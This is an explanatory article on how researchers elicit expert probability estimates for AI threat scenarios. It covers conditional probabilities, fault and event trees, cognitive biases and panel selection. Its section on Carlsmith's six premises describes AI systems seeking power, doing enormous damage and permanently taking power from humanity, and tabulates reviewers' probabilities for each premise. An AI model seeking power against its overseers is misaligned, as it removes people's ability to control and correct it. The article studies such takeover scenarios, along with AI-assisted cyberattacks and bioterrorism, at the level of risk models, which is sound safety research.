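# Asking Bench Scientists How Feasible Each Step of an AI Threat Scenario Is

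## Why researchers ask practitioners about single steps

Some feared AI catastrophes would require someone to do practical work, such as growing cells, writing malware or building a machine, with or without an AI system's help. Such events have few or no precedents, so researchers estimate their likelihood by dividing the scenario into steps and asking people who know that kind of work about each one. This is a form of structured expert elicitation, which collects experts' judgments of uncertain quantities by a fixed, documented procedure. Nuclear regulators have relied on it for decades, but its use for AI risk is recent and still rather experimental.

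### The gap between a test score and a risk

AI developers mostly measure capability. They give a model a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and see how many it solves. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that answers questions and carries out tasks in language. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) reports that the companies' safety frameworks set capability thresholds and attach precautions to each one, but set no threshold for the risk itself. In aviation, by contrast, the US regulator requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. A benchmark alone can't provide a figure of that kind.

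Researchers ask practitioners partly because a harm has many ingredients and a benchmark covers only some of them. An attack needs a willing attacker, a target, money, time and several things to go right. Benchmarks usually test a model working alone on a written problem that can be graded, whereas real tasks often have fuzzy objectives and outcomes that are hard to measure, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues for testing the person and the model together. Such tests can measure uplift, the change in success at a task that comes from access to an AI system. A higher benchmark score does not always mean more uplift, because a model with excellent exam results may add little for a person whose main difficulty is clumsy hands, while a much weaker model may add a lot for a person who lacks one piece of ordinary advice.

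*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) argues that until companies measure risk, they can't tell how much a precaution reduces it or whether the precaution is enough.

The same complaint comes up in biology. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends treating a safety evaluation like any other experiment and asking what the researchers measured and what claims the measurement supports. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines the gap between what biosecurity tests measure and an estimate of real-world risk.

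Capability tests can still be useful even when they don't settle how large a risk is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. But such a decision depends on a judgment about what the test score means, and it would be better to state that judgment openly.

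*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and raised it to 1.5% if LLMs gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The researchers then found that LLMs had already matched the team's score, which the median respondent had not expected until after 2030.

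So the score was in, and the score alone could not have told anyone whether 0.3% ought to become 1.5%, or 0.4%, or 10%. That conversion came entirely from people. The same people were also years out on the date, which is a reason to look hard at their other numbers, though predicting AI progress and judging a biological risk are different skills and a person may well have one without the other. (With safeguards on the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the median expert's estimate fell back to 0.4%.)

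### Too few catastrophes to count

Insurers can estimate how often houses burn down by counting past fires, but there are few cases of AI-related harm to count. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues describe data on realised harm as scarce. They make a partial exception for biological weapons, where the lack of attacks in recent years at least sets an upper bound on the risk.

That bound is looser than it sounds. A disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 60% chance of not happening in fifty years, so fifty years without one can't distinguish a 1% risk from a far smaller one. A record from the years before capable AI also leaves out any risk that AI adds.

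People give very different answers when asked for the overall probability of an AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites both an estimate of 25% by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and expert forecasts of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The institute describes Amodei's number as the probability of human extinction within the next few decades and the experts' numbers as the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, so these aren't forecasts of the same event. Readers can't tell from the numbers alone whether the forecasters disagree about the technology, the people who might misuse it, or what counts as a catastrophe.

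### One step at a time

The alternative is to write the scenario as a threat pathway, a sequence of events leading from an AI capability to a specified harm. A step is one event in the pathway, judged assuming the earlier events have happened. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses a six-part scenario in which some number of criminal groups each make some number of attempts a year, get into a large company's systems through deceptive emails, install malware, reach their objectives inside and cause a certain amount of economic damage.

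The phrase "on the condition that" does a lot of work here. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. Take a traveller who needs a bus and then a train. The bus is on time on 80% of days. When it is on time, the traveller catches the train 90% of the time, and when it is late, only 20% of the time. The chance that both things go well is

P(bus on time and train caught) = P(bus on time) × P(train caught, given bus on time) = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

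The traveller's overall chance of catching the train, including days when the bus is late but the traveller still makes it, is 76%. Both 90% and 76% are correct answers to "how likely is the traveller to catch the train?", depending on whether the question assumes the bus is on time. If an organiser wants the 90% but receives the 76% and multiplies it by 0.8, the result is 61% instead of 72%, because the late bus has been counted twice. The same error can occur with a panel of experts when a question leaves the condition vague.

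Most steps need two estimates of the chance of success, one without AI assistance (the baseline) and one with it. Uplift is the difference between them. Murray and colleagues gave their panel a baseline of 25% for the malware step. If a panel starts from that baseline and estimates a 35% chance of success with AI, the uplift is ten percentage points. The same uplift sounds much larger when expressed as a 40% relative increase.

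Researchers ask about single steps because each question is then narrow enough for someone to know something about it. A programmer with twenty years' experience may have a good idea of how often a certain kind of software project fails, even without a useful opinion on the probability of an AI catastrophe. Separate estimates for each step also show where people disagree. Murray and colleagues give this as a main reason for publishing their estimates in the cybersecurity report, though they advise against using the exact figures for decisions yet.

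### What a good judgment looks like

Experts rarely know a quantity exactly, so organisers often ask for a range. For example, someone estimating the drive to the airport might give a 90% interval of 35 to 70 minutes, meaning that they expect nine out of ten such ranges to contain the true time. An expert who knows little can honestly give a wide interval, but a narrower one is more useful if such intervals still contain the true value about 90% of the time.

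Calibration is the match between an expert's stated confidence and how often the expert turns out to be right. If an expert makes ten forecasts with 80% confidence in each, and eight come true, the expert looks well calibrated. If only five come true, the expert looks overconfident, and if all ten do, underconfident. Ten is a small sample, so even a perfectly calibrated expert would get exactly eight right only about 30% of the time. Five or fewer would still suggest overconfidence, because a perfectly calibrated expert would do that badly only about 3% of the time.

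A forecaster can also be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

Forecasts about catastrophes can't be checked against outcomes if the catastrophes never happen. Organisers usually get round this by also asking seed questions, whose answers they know or will learn, and scoring the experts on those. In *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, Cooke and Goossens review 45 expert panels, nearly all of which answered seed questions from their own fields. The scores are then used as a proxy for accuracy on the questions that nobody can check. How good a proxy they are depends on how much the two sets of questions have in common.

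### From RAND to reactor safety

The best-known procedure for collecting such judgments is Delphi, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of the answers, and answer again. *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes one experiment from a series known inside RAND as "Project Delphi". The aim was to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts.

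*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) found that opinions usually converged from round to round. Convergence doesn't establish accuracy, because a group can also converge on a mistake. In *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, Sackman (1974) called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Later users have modified the method. SaferAI, the organisation behind the three papers by Murray and colleagues, uses a version called the IDEA protocol, which has four stages: Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate.

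The large-scale precedent comes from nuclear safety. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) completed the Reactor Safety Study, its first attempt to estimate the probabilities of severe accidents in commercial plants. Reviewers criticised it, above all for how it handled uncertainty. The NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), known as NUREG-1150, repeated the analysis for five plants of different design. According to *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150*, the 1990 study used a formal process for eliciting and documenting expert judgment in response to critics of the 1975 study and of its own first draft.

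The analysis was structured much like a threat pathway. The analysts estimated how often an accident would damage the reactor core, then how likely the containment building was to fail given each type of damage, then how much radioactive material would escape, and finally how it would affect people nearby. Some of the inputs came from operating records, because plants have many pumps and valves and some of them fail. Nobody had comparable records of molten fuel coming into contact with concrete. *Expert opinion in risk analysis* says that some events were too rare or too severe for such questions to be resolved at the time, and that the experts who had studied them had the best information available.

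The NRC assembled seven panels of three to ten experts each. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) mentions several hundred experts, which is hard to reconcile with the roughly fifty names on the printed membership lists. Specialists in decision analysis warned the experts about overconfidence and had them practise on almanac questions with known answers. The experts then had one to four months to work on their issues. They met to discuss their methods but kept their numbers private, because people tend to shift their judgments towards the group's. This differs from Delphi, in which showing participants the group's answers is a central part of the method. The staff interviewed nearly all the experts individually, and the final average gave every expert's answer equal weight.

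The result had a mixed reception before it became a landmark. The 1987 draft drew some 800 pages of public comment, and the changes that followed were so large that the NRC told readers to stop using the draft. An advisory committee warned that only people who thoroughly understood the limits of the final results should use them. The NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities*, published in 2024, also cautions that elicitation evaluates existing knowledge and doesn't necessarily create any, and that it is no substitute for collecting data where that is practical.

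### What has to be true for this to work on AI

NUREG-1150 described five nuclear plants as they stood in March 1988. An AI scenario doesn't describe anything so fixed, because the models change within months and an attacker who fails one way can try another. The nuclear precedent therefore applies only partly, and the method's value for AI depends on whether dividing a scenario helps, whether hands-on experience improves judgment, and who is asked.

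The case for dividing a scenario into steps is that smaller questions are easier to answer. The NRC encouraged its experts to split their issues into parts, citing 1975 research that found this improves accuracy. But each of six estimates could be wrong, and a chain of steps may leave out the route that events actually take.

Hands-on experience hardly came up as a criterion in the nuclear case. Severe accidents are so rare that few people had practical experience of them, and the NRC picked people for their recognised expertise, as shown for instance by their publications. But many people have grown cells or written software. A bench scientist, or experimentalist, does the practical work of a field themselves, while a theorist studies, models or advises on such work without doing it.

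The main argument for asking bench scientists is that they have tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to write down and that people learn by doing or from a teacher. Someone with this knowledge should have a better idea of how often a procedure that looks simple on paper goes wrong, but may not be able to turn that idea into a sound probability. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate probability forecasts, specialize in this, though they may never have worked in a laboratory.

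Panel estimates can also suffer from selection bias, which is error that arises because the people who answer differ from those whose judgment is wanted. Scientists who agree to spend an afternoon estimating the risks of AI may be more worried about AI than their colleagues, or more sceptical and keen to say so, and they are less busy. A panel can follow every rule of procedure and still give the wrong answer because its members are unrepresentative.

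## Dividing a scenario into steps

Engineers have two standard diagrams for dividing up an accident. A fault tree works backward from the harm to its possible causes, and an event tree works forward from a trigger to what might happen next.

A fault tree for a car that won't start has that failure at the top. The main causes, such as a weak battery or a fuel problem, go below it, and each of those has its own causes below it. For example, the battery may be weak because the driver left the lights on or because the weather is cold. An event tree might instead begin with the driver leaving the lights on overnight. It then branches on whether the battery goes flat and, if it does, whether a neighbour has jump leads. The branches end with the driver getting to work on time or late.

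Each fork in an event tree has a conditional probability, and a single path through the tree from trigger to harm is a threat pathway. NUREG-1150 worked forward from triggers in this way. Working backward from the harm is better for finding causes nobody had in mind, because an event tree covers only what can follow from the chosen trigger.

### SaferAI's six-step method

SaferAI's December 2025 methodology paper applies these tools to AI. Murray and colleagues tested the method mostly on cyberattacks but also intend it for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They don't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as job losses.

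Murray and colleagues begin by choosing scenarios. Attackers range from hobbyists to powerful states, and combining them with the possible targets and kinds of attack gives about 560 combinations. The researchers discard the implausible ones and favour those that have happened before or in which AI seems likely to help most. They concede that this biases the selection towards familiar scenarios, but defend it because they are only looking twelve months ahead.

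Next they turn each scenario into four kinds of quantity, whose product is the expected harm per year:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

If ten groups each make five attempts a year, each attempt has a 2% chance of success, and each success does $3 million of damage, the expected damage is $3 million a year. The number of attackers is kept separate from the number of attempts each one makes because AI could tempt new people to try or let existing attackers work faster.

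The third step is to estimate the baseline for every quantity, using past incidents where possible, and to have at least one expert in the field review the whole model. To test whether a reviewer would catch mistakes, Murray and colleagues altered three of the twelve probabilities sent to a cybersecurity expert, along with the written reasons for them. The expert objected to all three. They conclude that the process works as planned, at least in cybersecurity. That conclusion seems a bit strong for a test with one reviewer and three errors, especially as big errors are easier to spot than small ones.

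In the fourth step, the modelers pick evidence about AI systems that bears on each quantity, usually a benchmark. In the fifth, experts estimate how the quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve the benchmark's tasks up to a given difficulty. In the cyber models, the modelers skip this for any probability whose baseline is already above 85%, since AI can't raise it by much.

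The last step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each quantity from the range an expert considered plausible, calculates the resulting harm, and repeats this many times. This produces a spread of possible totals instead of a single number.

### When to split and when to stop

Most of the judgment in this method is in deciding how finely to divide the chance of success. Murray and colleagues keep splitting a step until an expert could estimate each part and the model shows each separate way AI might help. They also have rules for what to leave out. To illustrate these with a harmless example, suppose the question is whether a first-time writer will get a novel published, and the steps are finishing the manuscript, finding an agent and having the agent sell the book.

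A good author photograph might help but isn't necessary, so it doesn't belong in the chain. If the chain already includes "finishes the manuscript", it shouldn't also include "has enough free time to write", because lack of time would then count against the writer twice. The rules also discourage steps whose outcome changes what comes next, such as whether the agent approaches a large publisher or a small one, since the two work differently from then on.

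As a stopping rule, Murray and colleagues advise against splitting a step if choosing the parts would introduce more error than asking about the whole step. This tends to happen when there is data on the outcome but not on how it comes about. For example, a literary agency may know exactly what share of manuscripts it accepts without knowing why it accepts them.

One argument is that fine steps are easier to judge but lose information. A literary agent who has sold first novels for twenty years has seen a few sell in odd ways, perhaps because a film producer read one on a train. If asked how often first novels sell, the agent will allow for such cases, including some they couldn't list. If asked instead about the submission, the editor's interest and the offer, the agent will leave those cases out. Experts may also imagine different routes without realising it. One may be thinking of a large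 publisher when estimating the editor's interest and another of a small press when estimating the offer, so the combined estimate doesn't describe a route that either had in mind.

Practitioners are worth asking partly because they know how often things work out in practice, by whatever route, and a very fine division loses that knowledge. It also takes a lot of expert time. Murray and colleagues report that a single model can take up to a month of part-time work from experts with a rare combination of skills.

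### Multiplying the steps

If every step on a route has to succeed, the chance of the whole route is the product of the steps:

P(route) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If the writer has an 80% chance of finishing the manuscript, then a 50% chance of finding an agent and then a 25% chance of a sale, the chance of publication is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.10.

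If any one of several independent routes is enough, it is easier to start from the chance that they all fail:

P(at least one route succeeds) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₖ).

If two writers each have an independent 10% chance of getting published, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19. Adding the two chances gives 0.20, which is too high because it double-counts the 1% chance that both get published.

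The second formula fails if the routes share a cause. One writer with two manuscripts has the same talent and contacts for both, and if the two books always succeeded or failed together, the chance of publishing at least one would still be only 10%. In a cyberattack, the attacker's skill is a shared cause, and SaferAI's method accounts for it as a separate part of the model. When taking one route rules out another, the method calculates the overall chance by averaging the routes' chances, weighted by how likely the attacker is to pick each.

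Small errors compound when the steps are multiplied. If everyone on a panel is too optimistic about the writer and puts each step ten percentage points too high, the answer becomes 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.189. This is nearly double the original 0.1, and about the same as adding a second route. If everyone is ten points too pessimistic, the answer becomes 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.042. A shared bias that nobody would notice in any single answer can therefore move the total across a more than fourfold range. Errors in different directions change the total much less. With the first step ten points too high and the second ten points too low, the result is 0.09.

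The same change in a step's probability also affects the total more when that probability is small. Raising the 80% step to 90% raises the total only from 10% to 11.25%, while raising the 25% step to 35% raises it to 14%. An organiser with limited time should therefore focus most on the accuracy of the small probabilities, which are also the hardest for people to judge.

Both formulas leave out routes that nobody thought of. The usual remedy is a "leak" term, an extra probability for causes outside the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero in their first models to keep things simple.

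### A six-parameter model of bioterrorism

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses the same kind of multiplication to estimate the risk of an individual or a very small group deliberately causing an epidemic. The model's six parameters are the number of people of a given type, the share of them who would have the technical ability, the share the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try in a given year, the likelihood that an attack would grow into an epidemic, and the number of people who would then die.

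Righetti's central estimate is a 0.15% chance of such an epidemic each year (range 0.02% to 1.4%), rising to about 1% (range 0.15% to 13%) if future AI systems passed certain capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards. The reviewers Righetti surveyed gave similar medians.

The top of the first range is higher than the central estimate with AI, but this doesn't imply that the model can't be used to distinguish the two situations.

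The two estimates share most of their inputs, so an error in a shared input would shift both in the same direction and largely cancel out when they are compared. The roughly sevenfold rise is therefore less uncertain than either estimate.

Estimating the six parameters also requires different kinds of knowledge. A bench scientist may be able to estimate what share of people could do a laboratory task, but has no special insight into how many of them would want to hurt anyone.

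### Six premises about power-seeking AI

These scenarios have a human attacker, whose chances without AI provide a baseline. A scenario in which people lose control of an AI system has no such baseline, but it can still be divided into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021) divides the argument that AI systems might take power from humanity into six premises, each of which assumes that the earlier ones are true. The last is that the result would be an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term prospects. Carlsmith gave the premises probabilities that multiply to about 5%, but later raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

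Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that employed Carlsmith, asked outsiders to review the argument, and twelve of the reviews are public. It also paid for forecasts from superforecasters, which Carlsmith discusses in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table compares Carlsmith's original numbers with the superforecasters' medians and with the answers of three reviewers, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Daniel Kokotajlo and David Thorstad.

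| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Aschenbrenner | Kokotajlo | Thorstad | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that make and carry out plans | 65% | 25% | 77% | 75% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look useful | 40% | 40% | 75% | 0.1% | 58% |
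| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 65% | 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 20% | 95% | 0.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 50% | 98% | 98% | 40% |
| Product of the six | 5% | 0.5% | 44% | 0.00002% | 0.2% |
| Overall estimate as given | 5% | 0.5% | 65% | 0.00002% | 1% |

The twelve reviewers' overall estimates range from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), with a median of about 3%. The highest estimate is more than three million times the lowest.

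Aschenbrenner's overall estimate is a tenth of Carlsmith's, though they give identical answers on three of the six premises. On the other three, Carlsmith's answers are 2.6, 2 and 1.9 times as high, and these modest differences multiply to a factor of about ten.

Thorstad and Carlsmith disagree most about the third premise, which Thorstad puts at 0.1% and Carlsmith at 40%. Thorstad's review asked for a better argument for the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that AI systems with all sorts of goals would tend to seek power because power is useful for almost anything. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) goes further and argues that the case for concern needs a strong version of the thesis, which none of the leading defences establishes. Readers who want to resolve this disagreement can therefore start with the argument for instrumental convergence.

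Carlsmith considers the last premise largely a question of ethics, and gives this as a reason not to defer to the superforecasters' 40%. Nobody has hands-on experience of the fifth premise, so this model divides the scenario into steps without relying on practitioners to assess them.

### Branches that nobody drew

The best-known experiment on fault trees tested whether people notice when a tree leaves something out, using a fault tree for a car that won't start (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, *Fault Trees*, 1978, reprinted in 2012). *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports the numbers.

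One group of students saw a tree with six main causes and a seventh branch for "all other problems". They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch would account for, and gave "all other problems" 7.8. A second group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The first group had assigned 39 failures in 100 to those three causes, so the second group should have put about 46.8 under "all other problems", but they put only 14. They assigned most of those 39 failures to the causes still shown.

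The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. With the full tree, the mechanics attributed 6 in 100 failures to "all other problems". With the shortened tree, they attributed 21.5 in 100 to that category, although the full-tree answers implied it should be 44.1.

The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures to "all other problems", while the students who saw the same shortened tree moved about 16%. This suggests that the mechanics were more sensitive to the omissions than Slovic and colleagues imply when they describe them as almost as insensitive as the students. The difference could be partly luck, because the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 people. However, a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened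 tree, although they still didn't correct for it fully.

Experience probably helps, but not enough to make up for an incomplete tree. This is a problem for a model whose leak term is set to zero, because the experts reviewing it may not notice how much is missing. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures as a whole less likely, so omissions can lower the total probability as well as distort the share assigned to each branch.

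Psychologists disagree about why people overlook causes that are missing from a fault tree. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: the missing causes may not come to mind (availability), people may be unsure which branch a problem belongs under (ambiguity), or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). Such trust would be quite reasonable if an expert drew the tree, and an organiser could reduce it by telling the panel that the tree may be incomplete. That warning wouldn't do much for someone who can't think of the missing causes.

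### More detail, more probability

Splitting a branch of a fault tree can distort judgment even when no causes are missing. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a cause seemed more important when they presented it as two branches instead of one, although adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers an explanation. In this theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it feels, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

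P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s is the support. Listing the parts of A generally raises its support. Suppose "death in an accident" has a support of 3 and "death from any other cause" has 7, which gives a judged probability of 30%. If the question instead mentions traffic accidents, drowning, electrocution and all other accidents, the support might rise to 5, and the judged probability would go up to 5/12, or about 42%. The event is the same in both questions. (The supports here are invented, but the direction of the change is what the theory predicts.)

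Considering the ways an event could happen can raise even experienced people's estimates of its probability. In an experiment with 32 men who had planned searches for missing people, those who first considered five ways the person could have left the search area thought it more probable that the person had left than the other participants did.

In a threat model, a long list of alternative routes therefore tends to raise the estimate, while a short list can lower it because people forget the routes that aren't listed. There doesn't seem to be a neutral level of detail that would let an organiser avoid both problems.

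### The multiple-stage fallacy

A long chain of necessary steps may instead make the total probability too low. Six steps at 50% each give a total of 1.6%, which may reassure a reader even though it mostly reflects the number of steps. Critics call this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith's survey of superforecasters included a description of two ways such a chain could bias the answer downward.

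When people estimate the probability of a step, they may fail to assume that the earlier steps have happened, or forget that the steps are correlated. For example, a writer who has found an agent has probably written a better book than average, so that book is more likely to sell than the average manuscript. Someone who pictures the average manuscript will underestimate the probability of every step after the first.

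People may also avoid extreme probabilities. If six steps each have a true probability of 99%, the probability that all six succeed is 94%. An expert who never goes above 90% for any step would estimate at most 53%.

The answers show some sign of this. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, compared with an overall estimate of 65%. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, compared with an overall median of 1%. Neither gap is conclusive, because an overall estimate can include catastrophes that the six premises don't cover, and a product of medians needn't match the median of the individual forecasters' products.

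Soares and another reviewer, Eli Lifland, also objected that Carlsmith lists the things that must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when one could instead list the things that must go right for humanity to avoid one. If there were ten such requirements, each with a 90% chance of being met, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would be only 35%. A commenter on Carlsmith's draft made the point more simply, saying that a 5% risk means being 95% confident of no disaster, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence".

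Carlsmith replies that leaving a claim whole has its own danger, because it can hide how many separate things must be true. That seems right. Reluctance to give extreme answers can also make the total too high, for example if a cautious expert gives 5% to a step that is nearly impossible.

The number of steps is partly a matter of taste. An appendix to Carlsmith's report uses fewer premises, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) uses four claims. If a panel's answer changes a lot when the same argument has four steps instead of six, the panel isn't estimating the risk very well. An easy check is to ask for the overall probability too, as the superforecasters' survey did. If it is far from the probability calculated from the steps, something has gone wrong, though the gap doesn't show which number to believe.

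### Attackers who choose

Unlike a nuclear reactor, an attacker looks for the weakest part of a safety system. In 2008 the US National Research Council criticised the Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessment on these grounds. The assessment used an event tree that treated terrorists' decisions as chance events, even though terrorists can study the defences and change their plans.

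An event tree can overstate the benefit of a defence if it keeps the probabilities of the attacker's choices fixed. Suppose a burglar is equally likely to try the front door or the back door, and either attempt succeeds 40% of the time. The owner then fits a perfect lock to the front door. If the event tree still assigns each door a 50% chance of being tried, it gives a new risk of 20%, half the original. But if the burglar sees the lock and goes to the back door instead, the risk is still 40%.

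SaferAI's rule against steps that change the later path simplifies its models but makes this kind of behaviour harder to represent. Righetti notes that experts have argued at length about whether quantitative risk assessment suits terrorism at all, and that the literature favours simple models, some qualitative discussion of the threat and a representative range of expert opinion.

An analyst can still reasonably put a probability on an attacker's choice, even if that choice isn't random, because the probability describes how unsure the analyst is about what the attacker will do. But it only holds for the defences the expert had in mind, so an analyst who changes the defences has to ask the expert for a new estimate.

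## Choosing whom to ask, and how the choice biases the answer

Once a scenario has been divided into steps, the organiser has to find people who can judge them. For a laboratory task, the organiser could ask a biologist who does it every week, or a biosecurity adviser who has never done laboratory work but often talks to biologists. Both would probably appear in the published study as "experts", but they might give quite different answers.

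### Doing the work and talking about it

The adviser has what Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise revisited I*, call interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field's work fluently without being able to do it. They distinguish this from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Collins spent years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, and by 2000 could argue heatedly with the project's director about whether the team understood the noise in a 40-metre prototype well enough to build detectors 4 kilometres long.

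Collins and Evans go further with their strong interactional hypothesis, which is that someone who has only the language can, in principle, do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They present this as a bold conjecture, and they didn't really believe it when they began testing it in 2007 by having blind people answer questions as if they could see. They were looking for the point at which fluency would no longer be enough, and were surprised not to find one.

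If the hypothesis is right, an organiser needn't insist on bench scientists, since a probability estimate is also a verbal answer. But the tests measure whether someone can pass for a practitioner, and an adviser could pass while being wrong about how often a procedure fails. Practitioners could be wrong about this too. The hypothesis also applies only to people who have spent a long time with those who do the work. Reading journal articles is a poor substitute, because articles mostly describe procedures that worked, while failures are discussed in informal conversation.

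Collins and Evans suggest that this kind of fluency decays without regular contact with practitioners. Even in the argument with the director, Collins drew on the objections of a disaffected physicist from the project. An adviser may therefore be repeating a practitioner's estimate, so it matters a lot which practitioners the adviser has been talking to.

### Who sits on AI risk panels

In published AI risk studies, "expert" often means someone who works on policy or security. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent panel, a Delphi study with 272 participants. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI lab, safety organisation or think tank, or three substantial research contributions on AI governance and risk. They chose which of 24 risks they knew enough about to rate. They could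 rate the risk from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks without ever having grown a cell or written malware. These criteria seem fine for ranking 24 broad risks, but they wouldn't be enough for judging a single practical step.

Two other panels come from the Forecasting Research Institute. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* covers the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts about a laboratory trial. The table compares the experts on these panels with those in four studies from earlier sections, leaving out the superforecasters.

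| Study | Experts and how they came to take part | Hands-on experience |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 AI risk specialists, through invitations, referrals, an open form and professional networks | Not a requirement |
| *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* | 80 experts, through advertising, existential-risk organisations, university departments and labs | Organisers kept roles and institutions confidential |
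| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | 46 experts from leading molecular biology labs, an engineering biology consortium, AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks | 76% reported expertise in laboratory biology |
| Parry and colleagues | 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts | Virologists know laboratory work well; less clear for the others |
| Righetti | 6 reviewers of a finished risk model | Described as biosecurity specialists |
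| Murray and colleagues (malware pilot) | 11 acceptances from 20 invitations to specialists in both cybersecurity and AI | Employers listed for nine people, practical experience not |
| Murray and colleagues (cyber risk models) | 9 acceptances from 43 invitations | Described as a track record in cybersecurity, or participation in similar studies |

The 46-person biorisk panel has the best claim to include bench scientists, since about 35 of its members reported expertise in laboratory biology. But 27 of those also reported expertise in biosecurity, so only about eight had the laboratory expertise alone. People with both kinds of expertise are useful panellists because they understand both the question and the task. But unlike most biologists, they have also decided that biological threats deserve their time.

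Hands-on experience is harder to establish in cybersecurity. Panels don't include working criminals, so the nearest substitutes are people who study attacks or test defences for a living. In the malware pilot, one panellist called a test task very impressive "even if I personally don't understand exactly what's going on at every stage". Another said they couldn't do it within four hours. These remarks don't disqualify either panellist, but both were judging at least part of the work as outsiders.

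### From twenty invitations to five full sets of answers

The malware pilot also shows how fast a panel can shrink. Murray and colleagues invited 20 people and 11 accepted. Two of the 11 couldn't attend, and two more had to leave after the first hour. The remaining seven answered every question. The researchers then excluded two people's answers because conversations after the workshop confirmed that those two had misread the question.

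The published answers cover seven people, but two of them stopped after the second of five tasks. Only five people, a quarter of those invited, gave a full set of usable answers. Three of them were in the first discussion group and two were in the second. Murray and colleagues note that the second group agreed more closely among themselves, but on the later tasks that group had only two people.

These losses don't all bias the result in the same way. Someone who leaves after an hour may have another meeting, whereas someone who turns down the invitation may think the exercise is silly. Dropping people who misread the question is reasonable, but misreadings that produce ordinary numbers may stay in the data because only the strange numbers attract attention.

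### People who gave up

People who succeeded at something are easier to find than people who tried it and stopped, because the successful ones have jobs in the field, their names are on papers, and colleagues recommend them. The resulting survivorship bias should make a step look easier than it is.

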